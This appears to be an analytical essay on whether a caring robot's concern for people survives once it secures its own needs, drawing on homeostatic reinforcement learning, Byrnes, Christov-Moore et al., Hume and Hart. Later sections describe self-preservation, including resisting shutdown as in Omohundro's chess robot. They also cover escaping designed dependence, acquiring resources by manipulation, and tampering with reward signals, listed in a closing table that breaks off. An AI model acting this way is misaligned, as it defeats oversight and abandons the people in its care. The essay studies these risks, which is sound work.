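# What happens to an artificial agent's care for others once it secures its own needs

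## Two ways to build a caring machine, and what it means to secure one's needs

Some researchers in neuroscience, robotics and artificial intelligence want to build machines that care about people, with a lasting disposition to protect and improve another's condition even when that leaves them worse off. One group proposes to give machines needs by giving them a body that can fail, internal states to keep in range, and distress they can share with others. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, proposes to work out people's innate social drives and write something like them into a machine's reward function. Under either proposal, the machine must still care about people once it can do much more for itself than it could when its designers tested it.

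A care robot in a nursing home might depend on the staff to charge its battery every evening and on a technician to replace its worn joints. It would then have good reason to keep the staff well and on its side, and it may behave kindly for years. Suppose an upgrade then lets it charge itself and make and fit its own spare parts, so its survival no longer depends on anyone in the building. Whether it still goes to a resident who has fallen in the night depends on why it went before, and "because it has needs" is an ambiguous answer.

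### Needs, drives and a rule for reward

Homeostasis is the process that keeps a body's internal states, such as energy or temperature, within the range the body needs to function. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* summarises the classical theory of motivation, in which motivated behaviour arises from this process. For example, an animal looks for food because its energy has dropped.

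Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds out by experience which actions bring the largest sum of rewards over time. Usually the designer decides what earns reward, points in a game for example. Homeostatic reinforcement learning ties reward to the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward as the meeting of a physiological need and proved that an agent which seeks reward in this sense is also pursuing a stable body. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write the rule as

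r = β(D_t − D_t+1)

where D is the drive, a number that measures how far the agent's internal states are from their set points. A set point is the value to which the agent's design returns it. The constant β only sets the scale. The agent earns reward when its drive falls from one moment to the next and pays a penalty when the drive rises.

In one of their simulated worlds Yoshida and Man put the set point for energy at 0, measured the drive as the square of the distance from it, set β at 100, and let a meal add 0.1. Leaving out the little energy that each step burns, the same meal has these values:

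- Hungry agent: energy goes from −0.5 to −0.4, the drive from 0.25 to 0.16, and the reward is 100 × 0.09 = 9.
- Full agent: energy goes from 0 to 0.1, the drive from 0 to 0.01, and the reward is 100 × (−0.01) = −1.

If a charger holds an agent exactly at its set point, the agent gets no reward from this rule whatever it does, because its drive never changes. Its needs no longer affect its behavior, which now depends on whatever else its designers put into the reward function. This is the simplest mathematical model of the robot after its upgrade.

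Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable only when damage or depletion makes it harder for the agent to look after itself, which leads to more depletion. For example, a robot is vulnerable if it slows down as its battery drains and so takes longer to reach the charger. Merely having a number to keep near zero, or losing points, does not make an agent vulnerable in this sense. An agent has secured its needs when it can guarantee its own energy, repair and integrity (the soundness of its body and of the machinery that runs it) without anyone else's help.

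### Machines with something at stake

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio gave the vulnerability proposal its best-known form in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They object that the usual definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals these are. They think an agent in an unpredictable world should hold self-preservation as the goal behind its other goals, as organisms do. In creatures with minds, feelings express the condition of the body and guide behaviour. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire an equivalent of feeling, and might then care about what it does. Caring in this sense only means having something at stake and does not yet involve anyone else.

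They think the body matters because a machine that nothing can hurt has no use for a sense of peril. A metal robot has little to fear from a scratch, whereas one with a soft skin full of sensors could detect a cut and start to repair it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that they also think a robot kept in working order by people doesn't need feelings, because it doesn't have to look after itself. This reasoning may pose a problem for the upgraded care robot, which might need feelings almost as little if it could maintain itself perfectly. It would still have to detect faults, but the alarms would be rare and brief, and little would depend on them.

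Man and Damasio argue that a self-protecting robot can be kept from turning on its makers, an old worry, provided that it also has access to the feelings of others. They ask for "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" and reduce their advice to two rules: feel good, and feel empathy. They do not claim that self-preservation makes a machine kind, and empathy is a separate rule because the rule about feeling good does not produce it.

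In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and seven others argued in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and had neglected affect, the part of empathy in which one creature's feelings stir another's. A machine that reads feelings without sharing them resembles a sociopath, because it can identify distress and produce the right words, but nothing deters it from causing more distress. They proposed AI that is both artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, where Damasio works, quotes him as saying that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

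The comparison with sociopaths supports giving machines empathy more than it supports making them vulnerable. Human sociopaths have bodies that bleed and tire, and Crable notes that they fear repercussions for themselves. They have everything engineers would have to build into a robot to make it vulnerable, yet they feel little or no concern for the pain of others. At least in people, then, vulnerability alone is not enough, and caring depends mostly on the empathic link to others.

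Crable also describes a design for which Damasio has received a US patent. Its programmers would label certain internal variables as the system's "integrity" or "health". Undesired actions would unbalance these variables, and good actions would stabilise them. A robot built this way could register a fall in "health" after neglecting a patient, even though no part of it had broken. This design builds the designers' judgement of good conduct directly into the robot's internal variables, which differs from letting care grow out of real fragility.

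### Copying the human social drives

Byrnes starts instead with the brain mechanisms that make people care about one another. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does what the genes specify. It contains dozens of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These drives do for a person roughly what the reward function does for a reinforcement-learning agent. Some of them concern other people, and Byrnes wants to write those down as legible pseudocode that fits everyday behaviour, evolution and the actual neurons. If someone builds an AGI that uses brain-like algorithms, he wants it to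 care intrinsically about people's welfare.

Genes cannot specify in advance what a person will learn. The concepts that the cortex learns carry no labels, yet the concept for "my friend is in pain" has to trigger an inborn reaction. Byrnes hypothesizes that inborn detectors for things like faces, voices and gait set a flag in the Steering Subsystem, and that learned associations let the mere thought of another person set it too. In his account, the flag briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling that the cortex produces in that moment then counts as the other person's, and a "compassion / spite circuit" turns it into reward or punishment.

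*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts this circuit's output into four streams, depending on whether someone sees another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: I want them happy, not suffering | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
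| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them suffering, not happy | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward is the reward an agent gets from believing that someone it likes feels good, with a matching punishment when it believes that person is suffering. Approval Reward is the reward it gets from believing that people it likes or admires think well of it. Belief alone is enough to trigger either one, so a friend's misery hurts even when the friend is far away, and a compliment you don't understand until an hour later pleases you when you understand it.

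Sympathy Reward is an example of a built-in social drive, a part of the reward function that responds to other people's states regardless of the agent's own needs. Its definition has no term for hunger or battery charge, so a full battery does not directly switch it off. How the drive behaves in an agent much more capable than a human is a separate problem.

Byrnes considers the division into two subsystems rock-solid, but he says his confidence falls as the argument proceeds, and he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The neuron groups at the centre of the circuit are hypothetical. If they don't exist, an engineer could still write a reward term for sympathy, but could not cite the human brain as evidence that it works.

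### What "care grounded in vulnerability" can mean

At least three mechanisms could lead a machine from having needs to caring about others, though advocates of vulnerable machines tend to speak of a single path. Each mechanism gives a robot a different reason to help others once its own needs are secure.

Care from dependence is helping others because one's own survival relies on them. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) write in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that when an agent expects its own long-run options to depend on others staying intact, protecting them becomes "instrumentally valuable". Before the upgrade, the robot needs a healthy technician to keep its joints working. Afterwards it doesn't, and it loses this motive to care unless it gains something else from people.

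Byrnes's account of desires is a reason not to rely on habit to fill the gap, even though a robot that has helped for years may have learned to treat helping as good in itself. He describes a desire as a learned concept that seems good because it was active just before a reward, and that persists only while it captures a real pattern in the reward function. In an agent that keeps learning, a desire that stops predicting reward soon fades. A reply in the discussion thread *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for* makes the same distinction in terms of evolution: an ideal planner would do many things as a means to an end that people and animals do because their innate reward function makes them seem valuable in themselves. Care that comes from dependence is of the planner's kind, a means to an end.

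An agent that cares from shared feeling is moved by another's state because it models that state on its own experience of need or pain. The robot understands a resident's exhaustion by comparing it to having a flat battery. Securing its own needs does not remove this motive at once, because it still remembers being in need. But that memory may lose its force in an agent that has not run low for ten years, and an agent that has never run low may have no such memory to draw on. An agent can also model another's state without being moved by it. In the simulations of Yoshida and Man, agents that could observe a partner's hunger but had no stake in it did not learn to share food.

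Coupling closes that gap by design. The programmer writes the other's distress into the agent's own drive:

D = D_self + w · D_other

The weight w, which Yoshida and Man set to 0.5, determines how much the other's distress counts. The agent's reward is then β times the fall in its own drive plus βw times the fall in the other's. With the earlier numbers, giving a meal that takes a partner from −0.5 to −0.4 earns the giver a reward of 4.5. If the giver is equally hungry, it would get 9 from eating the meal, so it eats the meal if only the immediate reward counts. If the giver is full, it would lose 1 by eating and gain 4.5 by giving. Under coupling, securing its own needs therefore makes an agent more likely to help, because it no longer gains more by eating the meal itself.

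The second part of the split rule rewards a fall in someone else's distress whether the agent is starving or safe, because it contains nothing about the agent's own body. That is nearly the definition of a built-in social drive. An engineer could delete D_self and the robot would still feed people. Coupling takes its vocabulary and inspiration from the vulnerability tradition, but in how the robot behaves after the upgrade, it is closer to Byrnes.

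The formula differs somewhat from Sympathy Reward. Its weight is a constant that the programmer chooses, whereas the corresponding weight in Byrnes's circuit grows with how important the other person seems and changes sign when a friend becomes an enemy. The formula also has no counterpart to Approval Reward. Unlike the formula, Byrnes's circuit requires the agent to have feelings of its own, because it reads the other person's state from a brief simulation in the machinery that normally registers one's own body. Yoshida and Man gave some of their agents a comparable skill. These agents learned to decode a partner's expressions from how their own internal states showed outwardly. In both designs, the agent's own needs may help it perceive distress, while a separate part of the reward function makes the distress matter. If this division is right, an agent that has secured its own needs could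 keep caring about others' distress but slowly become worse at noticing it.

### Securing a need and tampering with its signal

The care robot could also reduce its drive to zero without charging its battery. Suppose the battery is at 20 per cent and the set point is 100. If the robot installs a reliable charger and the battery fills, it has secured its need. It tampers if it changes the signal that represents the battery's state, or how it values that signal, without changing the state itself. For example, it might rewrite the sensor to report 100 or lower the set point to 20. Either edit would bring the drive to zero, as a charger would, but the battery would still be at 20 per cent and draining.

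The border is not always sharp. A robot that lowers its energy set point before a quiet night, as a hibernating animal lets its temperature drop, has changed an internal standard without harming itself. Such a change is harmless as long as the system's actual state still lets it keep working.

Because the robot is vulnerable, it soon stops moving if it registers a full battery when the battery is empty. Coupling doesn't protect the resident from the robot's errors in this way. If the robot edits its reading of the resident's pain, or sets w to zero, the resident goes on suffering and the robot keeps running. People can do something similar to a lesser degree. Byrnes observes that Sympathy Reward motivates people to reduce suffering but also to ignore it, since looking away also stops the unpleasant feeling. An agent can therefore edit away its concern for others without having secured its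 own needs, and securing them need not remove that concern.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has built a machine that first depended on people, or shared their distress, and then secured its own needs. Existing work consists of theory, experiments with artificial agents, experiments that dull pain or distress in people and animals, and observations of people whom wealth, power or safety has made less reliant on others. So far, the needs of artificial agents have mostly been variables in a program. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), a recent attempt at a "mortal" agent, tested one frozen configuration in a single scripted environment. It acknowledges that this falls short of the physical case, in which sensors, actuators and the hardware behind the agent's decisions stay exposed to open-ended wear. A drug that dulls pain acts on a signal, so experiments with such drugs are more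 relevant to an agent that tampers with its signals than to one that secures its needs. Rich people come closer to having secured their needs, but they still age and fall ill, and if Byrnes is right, they also have inborn social drives that wealth doesn't remove. Their conduct is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave if its kindness depended only on its needs.

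## Theory of an agent that no longer needs others

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that an agent's own needs can lead it to care for others. Their paper, *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, became *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* when they revised it in 2026. It presents a theoretical framework, and they leave simulations of their own for later. Much of its vocabulary comes from Heidegger, Spinoza and Nietzsche, but each step of the argument also makes sense in the plainer terms of reinforcement learning.

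### From mortality to care

The argument starts from an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Its sensors, motors and policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) are physical, so events in the world can change or break them. The agent can also die, which here means entering a terminal state that no action leads out of. In an ordinary experiment, a simulated agent restarts after such a state, but this agent does not. It also drifts towards terminal states if it does nothing, because disorder grows unless something spends energy to hold it back. For example, a care robot that nobody charges or repairs runs out of power, and its joints eventually seize.

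An agent lasts under these conditions only if it keeps working against the drift. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat a drive to persist as fundamental to any embodied agent. Mortality alone doesn't supply that drive, since a dishwasher can break down permanently but has no drive to prevent it. Evolution gave animals the drive by eliminating those that lacked it, and an engineer would have to program it or imitate that selection.

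They next propose that an agent can persist for as long as possible by increasing its empowerment, which measures how much its actions can influence its own future situations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put this idea into mathematical form in 2005. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms in the next minute has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A robot with a dead battery can only stay where it is, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A dead agent also has zero empowerment, so an agent seeking empowerment avoids death even if nobody rewards survival. Greater control also gives it more ways to find power or repairs when it needs them.

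Whether an action increases an agent's power depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Sleep leaves an animal almost helpless for some hours but lets it do more over a year, and a person may build up savings, a general kind of power, and then spend them on an operation. Over long horizons, other agents start to matter because they can close off some futures and open others. Christov-Moore and colleagues think care grows from this, since keeping oneself going "may, in many cases, entail supporting the viability of others". They think mortality also gives an agent a motive to care, because it can carry its striving past its own death by helping those who will outlive it.

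The last step, from long-range self-interest to care, is the weakest. An agent that has to predict other people can use its predictions either to help them or to outwit them. The 2026 revision counts the accuracy of an agent's predictions as part of its empowerment, so an agent could gain empowerment by locking a resident in a bedroom, where the resident is easier to predict. Christov-Moore and colleagues list the behaviour of empowerment-seeking agents in competition, rather than cooperation, as a topic for future study. Until someone studies it, this last step is a conjecture about which environments agents will find themselves in.

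The argument also has an internal tension. According to the same text, greater empowerment "enables a decrease in vulnerability", because an agent with more control can better avoid damaging states. An agent that follows its drive successfully therefore becomes less and less like the fragile agent the argument started with. It stores spare parts, finds a second power source and learns to repair itself. If it can replace every part of itself, it may no longer expect to die, and then it doesn't need anyone to outlive it.

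A homeostatic drive such as hunger stops at its set point, but empowerment has no set point. This helps the argument, because an agent whose needs are secure would still want more control and might still want people who can do things it cannot. Its interest in them shrinks as its own abilities grow. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that others' welfare becomes relevant to an agent as it extends itself over states it can "influence but not fully control". A very capable agent may come to control those states fully, or find that it can do without them.

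### When helping stops paying

Care from dependence is the easiest kind to follow through this change, because it comes down to a comparison of costs and benefits. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that in any month the care robot has a probability p of a breakdown that it cannot repair. Rescue by its technician is worth 100 units to the robot, keeping the technician well costs 2 units a month, and a neglected technician won't come. Helping pays as long as

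100p > 2, that is, p > 0.02.

| Chance of needing rescue in a month | Expected value of rescue | Cost of keeping the technician well | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The motive disappears when the robot's chance of needing the technician falls to just below 2 per cent, even though the robot can still break down and die. For example, a repair kit that fixes four out of five breakdowns would lower that chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which is enough to remove the motive, although the robot would break down as often as before.

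A defender of the argument could reply that 100 is far too low a value for survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe entry into a terminal state as effectively infinitely irreversible, and an agent that acted on this would be very cautious. If rescue is valued at 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.02 per cent, and the robot keeps looking after the technician even at very low probabilities. But an agent that values its life so highly will also want the most safety from each unit of resources it uses. Once a spare motor protects it better than a healthy technician for the same resources, it will choose the motor first. Placing a higher value on survival therefore keeps the robot caring for people only while they protect it as efficiently as the alternatives.

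Growing ability could also reduce the resources the robot needs to be kind. If it learns to keep the technician well with 0.2 units instead of 2, the original threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. The outcome then depends on whether the robot's need for rescue falls faster than the resources required to earn it, which the theory doesn't predict.

Even at 5 per cent, this motive is narrow. It gives the robot a reason to keep the technician fit for work, but not to want the technician to be happy. It gives no direct reason to go to a resident who has fallen in the night, since the resident can't repair anything. The robot might go to avoid angering the staff, but staying away would also satisfy it if they never found out.

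### Whether a remembered need is enough

A robot motivated by shared feeling may still know what a flat battery is like long after its last one. Whether that knowledge still motivates it depends on where its feelings come from. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that affect comes from changes in predicted integrity, the agent's own forecast of whether it will stay in working order. A worsening forecast feels bad, and one that the agent can't correct at once produces stress. In a secured agent, the forecast hardly changes. If only present threats to its own body can make it feel anything, the robot could remember nearly running flat in perfect detail and still not be moved. For the memory to work as a motive, recalling the event would have to bring back some of the old alarm, and the designers would have to build that in.

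A better case for early need rests on a distinction that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart draws in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He separates facts that give people a reason to have a rule from facts that merely cause them to have one. Psychologists might find, he says, that no moral code can take hold unless families feed and nurture young children in certain ways. Good nurture would then be a cause of morality, but not anybody's reason for being moral. People don't lose their conscience when they stop needing to be fed. Early vulnerability could be a cause of this kind for a machine. Christov-Moore and colleagues seem to hope for something similar when they write of agents "shaped by vulnerability and mortality from the outset", whose drives would then resemble those of living things.

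This would work only if the early period has an effect that later experience doesn't erase. Byrnes's account of desires suggests that an agent that keeps learning may lose a learned concern once that concern stops predicting reward. Engineers could freeze the concern, but then it would last because of the freezing rather than the early period. Human childhood also shapes a creature that already has social instincts, if Byrnes is right about them. An early shortage of power might teach a machine without such instincts only to save power.

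It also matters whether concern arises from the robot's own vulnerability or from that of the person it cares for. Christov-Moore and colleagues draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and on feminist care ethics, a school of moral philosophy centred on caring relationships, for the idea that vulnerability calls forth concern. In a nursing home, the most obviously vulnerable person is the resident on the floor, who is just as vulnerable after the robot's upgrade as before it. If the resident's vulnerability calls for a response, making the robot secure doesn't remove the reason to help. The robot must still be disposed to respond, but this reading gives no reason why only a mortal machine could be.

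### What coupling leaves in place

Coupling is much less vulnerable to the problem, because even when a perfect charger holds the agent's own drive at zero, the agent is still rewarded for relieving someone else's distress.

A secure agent also loses less by giving away its own energy. In Yoshida and Man's simulated world, again with β = 100 and w = 0.5, a robot that gives 0.1 of its energy to a partner at −0.5 gains 4.5 units of reward from the partner's relief. If the robot is also at −0.5, the gift takes it to −0.6, which raises its own drive from 0.25 to 0.36 and loses it 11 units. It would end up 6.5 worse off, so it keeps its energy. If it starts at its set point, it loses only 1 unit and regains that at the charger, so it ends up 4.5 ahead.

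In a sense, a coupled agent never secures all its needs, because one of them depends on another agent's body. Its care can therefore outlast its own fragility. Christov-Moore and colleagues call a set of simulations in which agents helped only when coupled the evidence most directly relevant to their account of care. But these simulations give little support to the longer route from mortality through empowerment, because the concern for the partner came from a term that the programmers had written.

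The term covers only what its designers thought to measure. If it records whether residents are fed, warm and free of pain, a robot that kept them all in bed would score well. The robot might also lower the term's value by editing it directly, which is a separate danger from the robot having secured its own needs.

### People as the weaker party

*Of Justice*, a section of David Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), considers what the strong owe to those they do not need. Hume imagines a rational species living among human beings but too weak in body and mind ever to make them feel its resentment. He thinks people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" under the laws of humanity, but not justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises. In his view, the rules of justice exist because they benefit everyone who keeps them, and people would gain nothing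 by keeping them with these creatures.

If an agent had secured its own needs, human beings would be the weak creatures in Hume's account. They would keep their possessions only with the agent's permission, and its compassion and kindness would be "the only check" on its will. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes this relationship in social-sounding terms, such as command, obedience and tenure, but denies that it is a society, because a society needs some degree of equality. A nursing home run by such an agent could also look like a society from outside, with requests, permissions and an orderly routine, even though the residents could not hold the agent to any of it.

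In Hume's example, care that comes from dependence ends when justice does, since both last only while they are useful to the stronger side. Humane treatment survives because it never depended on usefulness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists kindness and benevolence among what Hume calls the natural virtues. Hume assumes that the powerful in his example are human beings, who already have some compassion, but someone would have to build compassion into a machine.

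He also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on compassion. He writes that their superiority tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in this position towards the peoples of the Americas, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". These Europeans had ordinary human sympathies, and the inequality was partly imagined. So a builder cannot assume that an inborn concern for others will survive a large difference in power merely because it doesn't depend on need.

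Hume describes two more cases in which creatures have all they need. In one, nature supplies everybody with everything they could want. Nobody there would ever think of justice, but every other social virtue would flourish and grow "tenfold". In the other, each individual can preserve itself and reproduce without help, has no society with others, and loves only itself. Such a being would put itself before every other, since it is bound to none by ties "either of nature or of interest". The first creatures still have human affections and the second never had any, so self-sufficiency on its own doesn't determine how a being treats others. A machine whose concern for others depended entirely on needing them would lose its ties of interest when it secured its needs, and it would have no ties of nature to others.

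Hart lists some plain facts about human beings that explain why every lasting society forbids certain things. One is that people can hurt each other. If they grew protective shells, as some animals have, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. Another is approximate equality, meaning that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help, so it makes sense for everyone to accept limits. An agent that had secured its needs would be neither vulnerable to people nor roughly equal to them. People would want the rule against killing as much as ever, but the agent would have lost its self-interested reason to agree to it.

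An agent that no longer needs others would not necessarily start killing. Hart warns against concluding from people's need for rules that they are basically selfish, and he observes that angels, who are never tempted to do harm, could do without rules. Between equals, mutual need makes up for some of what altruism lacks. An agent that needed nobody would have only its altruism, so any gap in that altruism would matter more.

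### Needs that never end

One objection is that no agent can secure its needs for good. Disorder keeps growing and parts wear out. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow for constraints such as ageing even in an agent with the healthiest possible policy. They also point out that today's agents run on hardware that people sustain through "massive investment and constant external maintenance". Without that upkeep, a machine that turned against its engineers now would soon stop working.

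All this is true, but the agent's care still depends on its needing others. In the worked example the motive failed at 2 per cent, a long way from perfect safety. An agent can also need energy, spare parts and cooling forever without needing people to provide them, because other machines, including copies of itself, might do it. The suggestion that a body gives an agent a stake in its environment has the same problem. A robot may need a stable power supply and a dry building but not clean drinking water or a harvest, so it could look after its own surroundings very well and still let them become bad for people.

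### Larger selves and wider care

A more ambitious reply is that a capable agent's self expands to include others, so its needs are no longer only its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this expansion to be "structured by reliability, coordination, and shared future viability". On their view, partners who meet these conditions become part of what the agent preserves.

The biology behind this idea comes partly from *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022). Cells in a tissue connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly between them. An injury to one cell can send a burst of calcium into its neighbour, which cannot detect which cell the injury happened to. A cell that harms its neighbour therefore harms itself within seconds. Doctor and colleagues say the connected cells are as selfish as before, but the self they act for is now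 larger.

For cells, the larger self lasts as long as the channels between them stay open. Cells that lose too many of these connections can go back to behaving like single-celled organisms, multiplying and treating the rest of the body as their surroundings, and the result is cancer. The care robot's connection to a resident is looser from the start, because it gets readings from a camera or a wristband and always registers the pain as someone else's. To reproduce what the cells have, an engineer would again need coupling, so that the resident's distress acts on the robot as its own does, and would also need to keep the robot from closing the channel.

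Without such a link, requiring reliability and coordination for membership is a poor way to protect people. A frail resident with dementia is neither reliable nor well coordinated. Healthy adults may not seem so either to a machine that thinks many times faster than they do, while copies of the machine would easily qualify. Hume described how the boundaries of justice widen from families to nations as people's dealings with each other grow, but the rules "lose their force" beyond the point where they are useful. An agent's circle could widen in the same way and still exclude humanity.

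Doctor and colleagues seem to go further, arguing that care and intelligence grow together. They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be for an agent, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the ability to identify and seek that relief. They compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue, which they represent as a region of space and time called a care light cone. A bacterium's cone covers nearby sugar over a few moments. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, while a human can work for things that will happen after their own death. If an agent makes relieving other beings' stress a primary goal, its cone has to grow, and by these definitions so does its intelligence.

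Doctor and colleagues argue that care leads to intelligence, but they doubt the reverse, so a very intelligent agent might not care widely. They consider an agent that vows only to know everything there is to know, and they find it less impressive than one that vows to help all beings, because knowledge pursued for its own sake contains no drive to change anything. The first agent could become very knowledgeable and never lift a resident off the floor.

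An agent with a wide cone of care isn't necessarily kind. "Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" discusses Māra, a figure of evil in Buddhist scripture who wants nothing for himself and works to keep every being from awakening. By the paper's measure, his concern is enormous. The paper ranks it below that of the Bodhisattva, who vows to help everyone, because Māra only wants to keep things as they are, whereas the Bodhisattva's task of transformation never ends. That may be a fair way to compare how much the two have to keep track of, but it doesn't measure whether their concern is good for others. In this framework, caring about something means spending effort on its condition, which includes a jailer's effort to keep prisoners confined.

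The Buddhist part of the argument may not solve this problem, because an agent can lose its reason to put itself first without gaining a reason to help others. On the view that Doctor and colleagues describe, an agent that sees there is no single, lasting self no longer has a reason to favour its own interests, and concern for all beings follows naturally. A very intelligent machine might well come to doubt that it has such a self, especially if it can run as several copies. But it could then conclude that nobody's interests matter, including its own. Doctor and colleagues themselves note that an agent's goals cease to exist when its care light cone shrinks to a point.

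### Dependence that lasts by design

Designers could try to keep the agent from securing its own needs. They might build a robot that depends on a component only people can make, or one that shuts down every month unless a person renews its licence. The agent would then remain likely to need human help, so by the calculation in the worked example, it would still benefit from helping.

But the arrangement also gives the robot a reason to escape it. Suppose, as before, that the robot has a 5 per cent chance of needing rescue each month and spends 2 units a month to keep its technician well. Suppose also that the technician fails to turn up one time in ten. The robot then loses another 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 units a month on average, so dependence uses up 2.5 units a month, or 300 over ten years. The robot would be better off if it could find a way to make the repair reliably by itself for less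 than 300 units. The designers have to block every such way for as long as the robot is in service, and the robot will find more of them as it becomes more capable.

Dependence also makes the robot need people's help, which is not quite the same as needing them to fare well. A person who renews the licence out of fear helps the robot as much as one who renews it gladly. Designers could require free and informed consent, but the robot would then depend on whatever test they use to recognise it, and might learn to satisfy the test. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, the recent experiment with a simulated mortal agent, leaves open how people would treat a machine whose requests and refusals help to keep it going. Staff who felt sorry for the robot might hand over the spare parts themselves.

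The designers might instead make the robot want to remain dependent, so that it would have no motive to escape. But anyone who can make a machine permanently want to depend on people could presumably give it a lasting concern for their welfare, which would do more for the residents.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. This could well hold while the agent is weak, but it would no longer share a priority such as keeping the power on once it had its own supply.

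### The risk on the way to security

An agent that is still insecure, but already able to do something about it, may be more dangerous than either a helpless agent or a safe one. The underlying problem, described early on in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), is that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the person keeps trying, it has a reason to kill them, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

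Omohundro thinks such a system would also make its body tougher, keep spare copies of its data, spread itself over several places, guard against intrusion and perhaps replicate itself. These are close to the steps by which an agent secures its needs. Each also makes it harder for people to switch the agent off or correct it, so the staff may lose control of it well before it stops having reasons to fear them.

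The chess robot has no needs in the homeostatic sense and protects itself only because it can't win games otherwise. If the argument is sound, leaving a machine without needs doesn't avoid the problem. Giving it needs still makes a difference, because it then wants survival as an end in itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a case in which one of two AI systems with the same goal destroys itself so that the more capable one can take over. A machine could do that if survival was only a means to its goal, but one that also wanted survival as an end in itself would have a reason to refuse.

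Resources raise a similar problem, which continues after the agent is safe. Almost any goal goes better with more energy, material and computing power, and Omohundro expects systems to want them early, both to use them for longer and to keep others from getting them first. When someone else owns the resources, an agent can get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Between rough equals, trade is often the best option, which is another form of Hart's point about equality. An agent that no longer fears retaliation has less reason to trade. Omohundro also expects it to keep moving resources to wherever an extra unit serves its goals best. If those goals contain nothing about people, the agent will sooner or later have a better use for the building's electricity somewhere else.

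These conclusions assume an agent that consistently calculates how to advance its goals, and Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that a system acts on unless something in it counteracts them. He proposes two remedies, prosocial terms in the system's own goals and enforceable laws. Enforcement depends on people being strong enough to carry it out, so it would be most useful early on and might fail against an agent that had fully secured itself. A prosocial term doesn't depend on people's strength, and the drive to self-protection could even help preserve it, since Omohundro argues that a rational system usually guards its goals against change more carefully than anything else it has.

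For an agent with such a term, insecurity would threaten its care for others more than security would. Omohundro describes a system that becomes very poor and accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. A care robot about to run out of power might similarly give up some of its concern for the residents in exchange for power, but one with a reliable charger would have no need to.

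## Theory of an agent that can alter its own internal states

A robot with a reliable charger doesn't need to give up its concern for the residents to meet its own needs, but it may still have a reason to switch that concern off. A coupled agent earns reward when w · D_other, the weighted distress of someone else, goes down. It can reduce this value by helping that person or, if it can alter its own internal states, by lowering the weight w.

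Suppose the care robot has w = 0.5 and β = 100, and a resident's energy is −0.5, so the resident's drive is 0.25. Five meals of 0.1 would bring the drive to zero and earn the robot a total of 100 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5. If the robot instead sets its reading of the resident's drive to zero, it earns the same 12.5 at once without preparing any meals. A robot that feeds the resident gains no advantage when the hunger returns the next day, because it loses reward as the hunger grows and at best earns the same amount back by relieving it, while the false reading stays at zero without further work.

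### Six places to tamper

A resident's hunger can affect the robot only if the resident shows it and the robot notices and interprets the signs. The reward function then compares the result with a set point and multiplies it by w. The robot can interfere with any of these steps and with the sensors that monitor its own body.

| Where the robot interferes | Example |
|---|---|
| Its own sensor | It rewrites its battery gauge to report 100 per cent when the battery holds 20 |
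| The set point | It lowers the energy level that counts as normal for a resident from 0 to −0.5, so a hungry resident counts as well fed |
| The weight on the other's distress | It changes w from 0.5 to 0 |
| The model that reads the other's expression | It retrains the model to classify a grimace as a smile |
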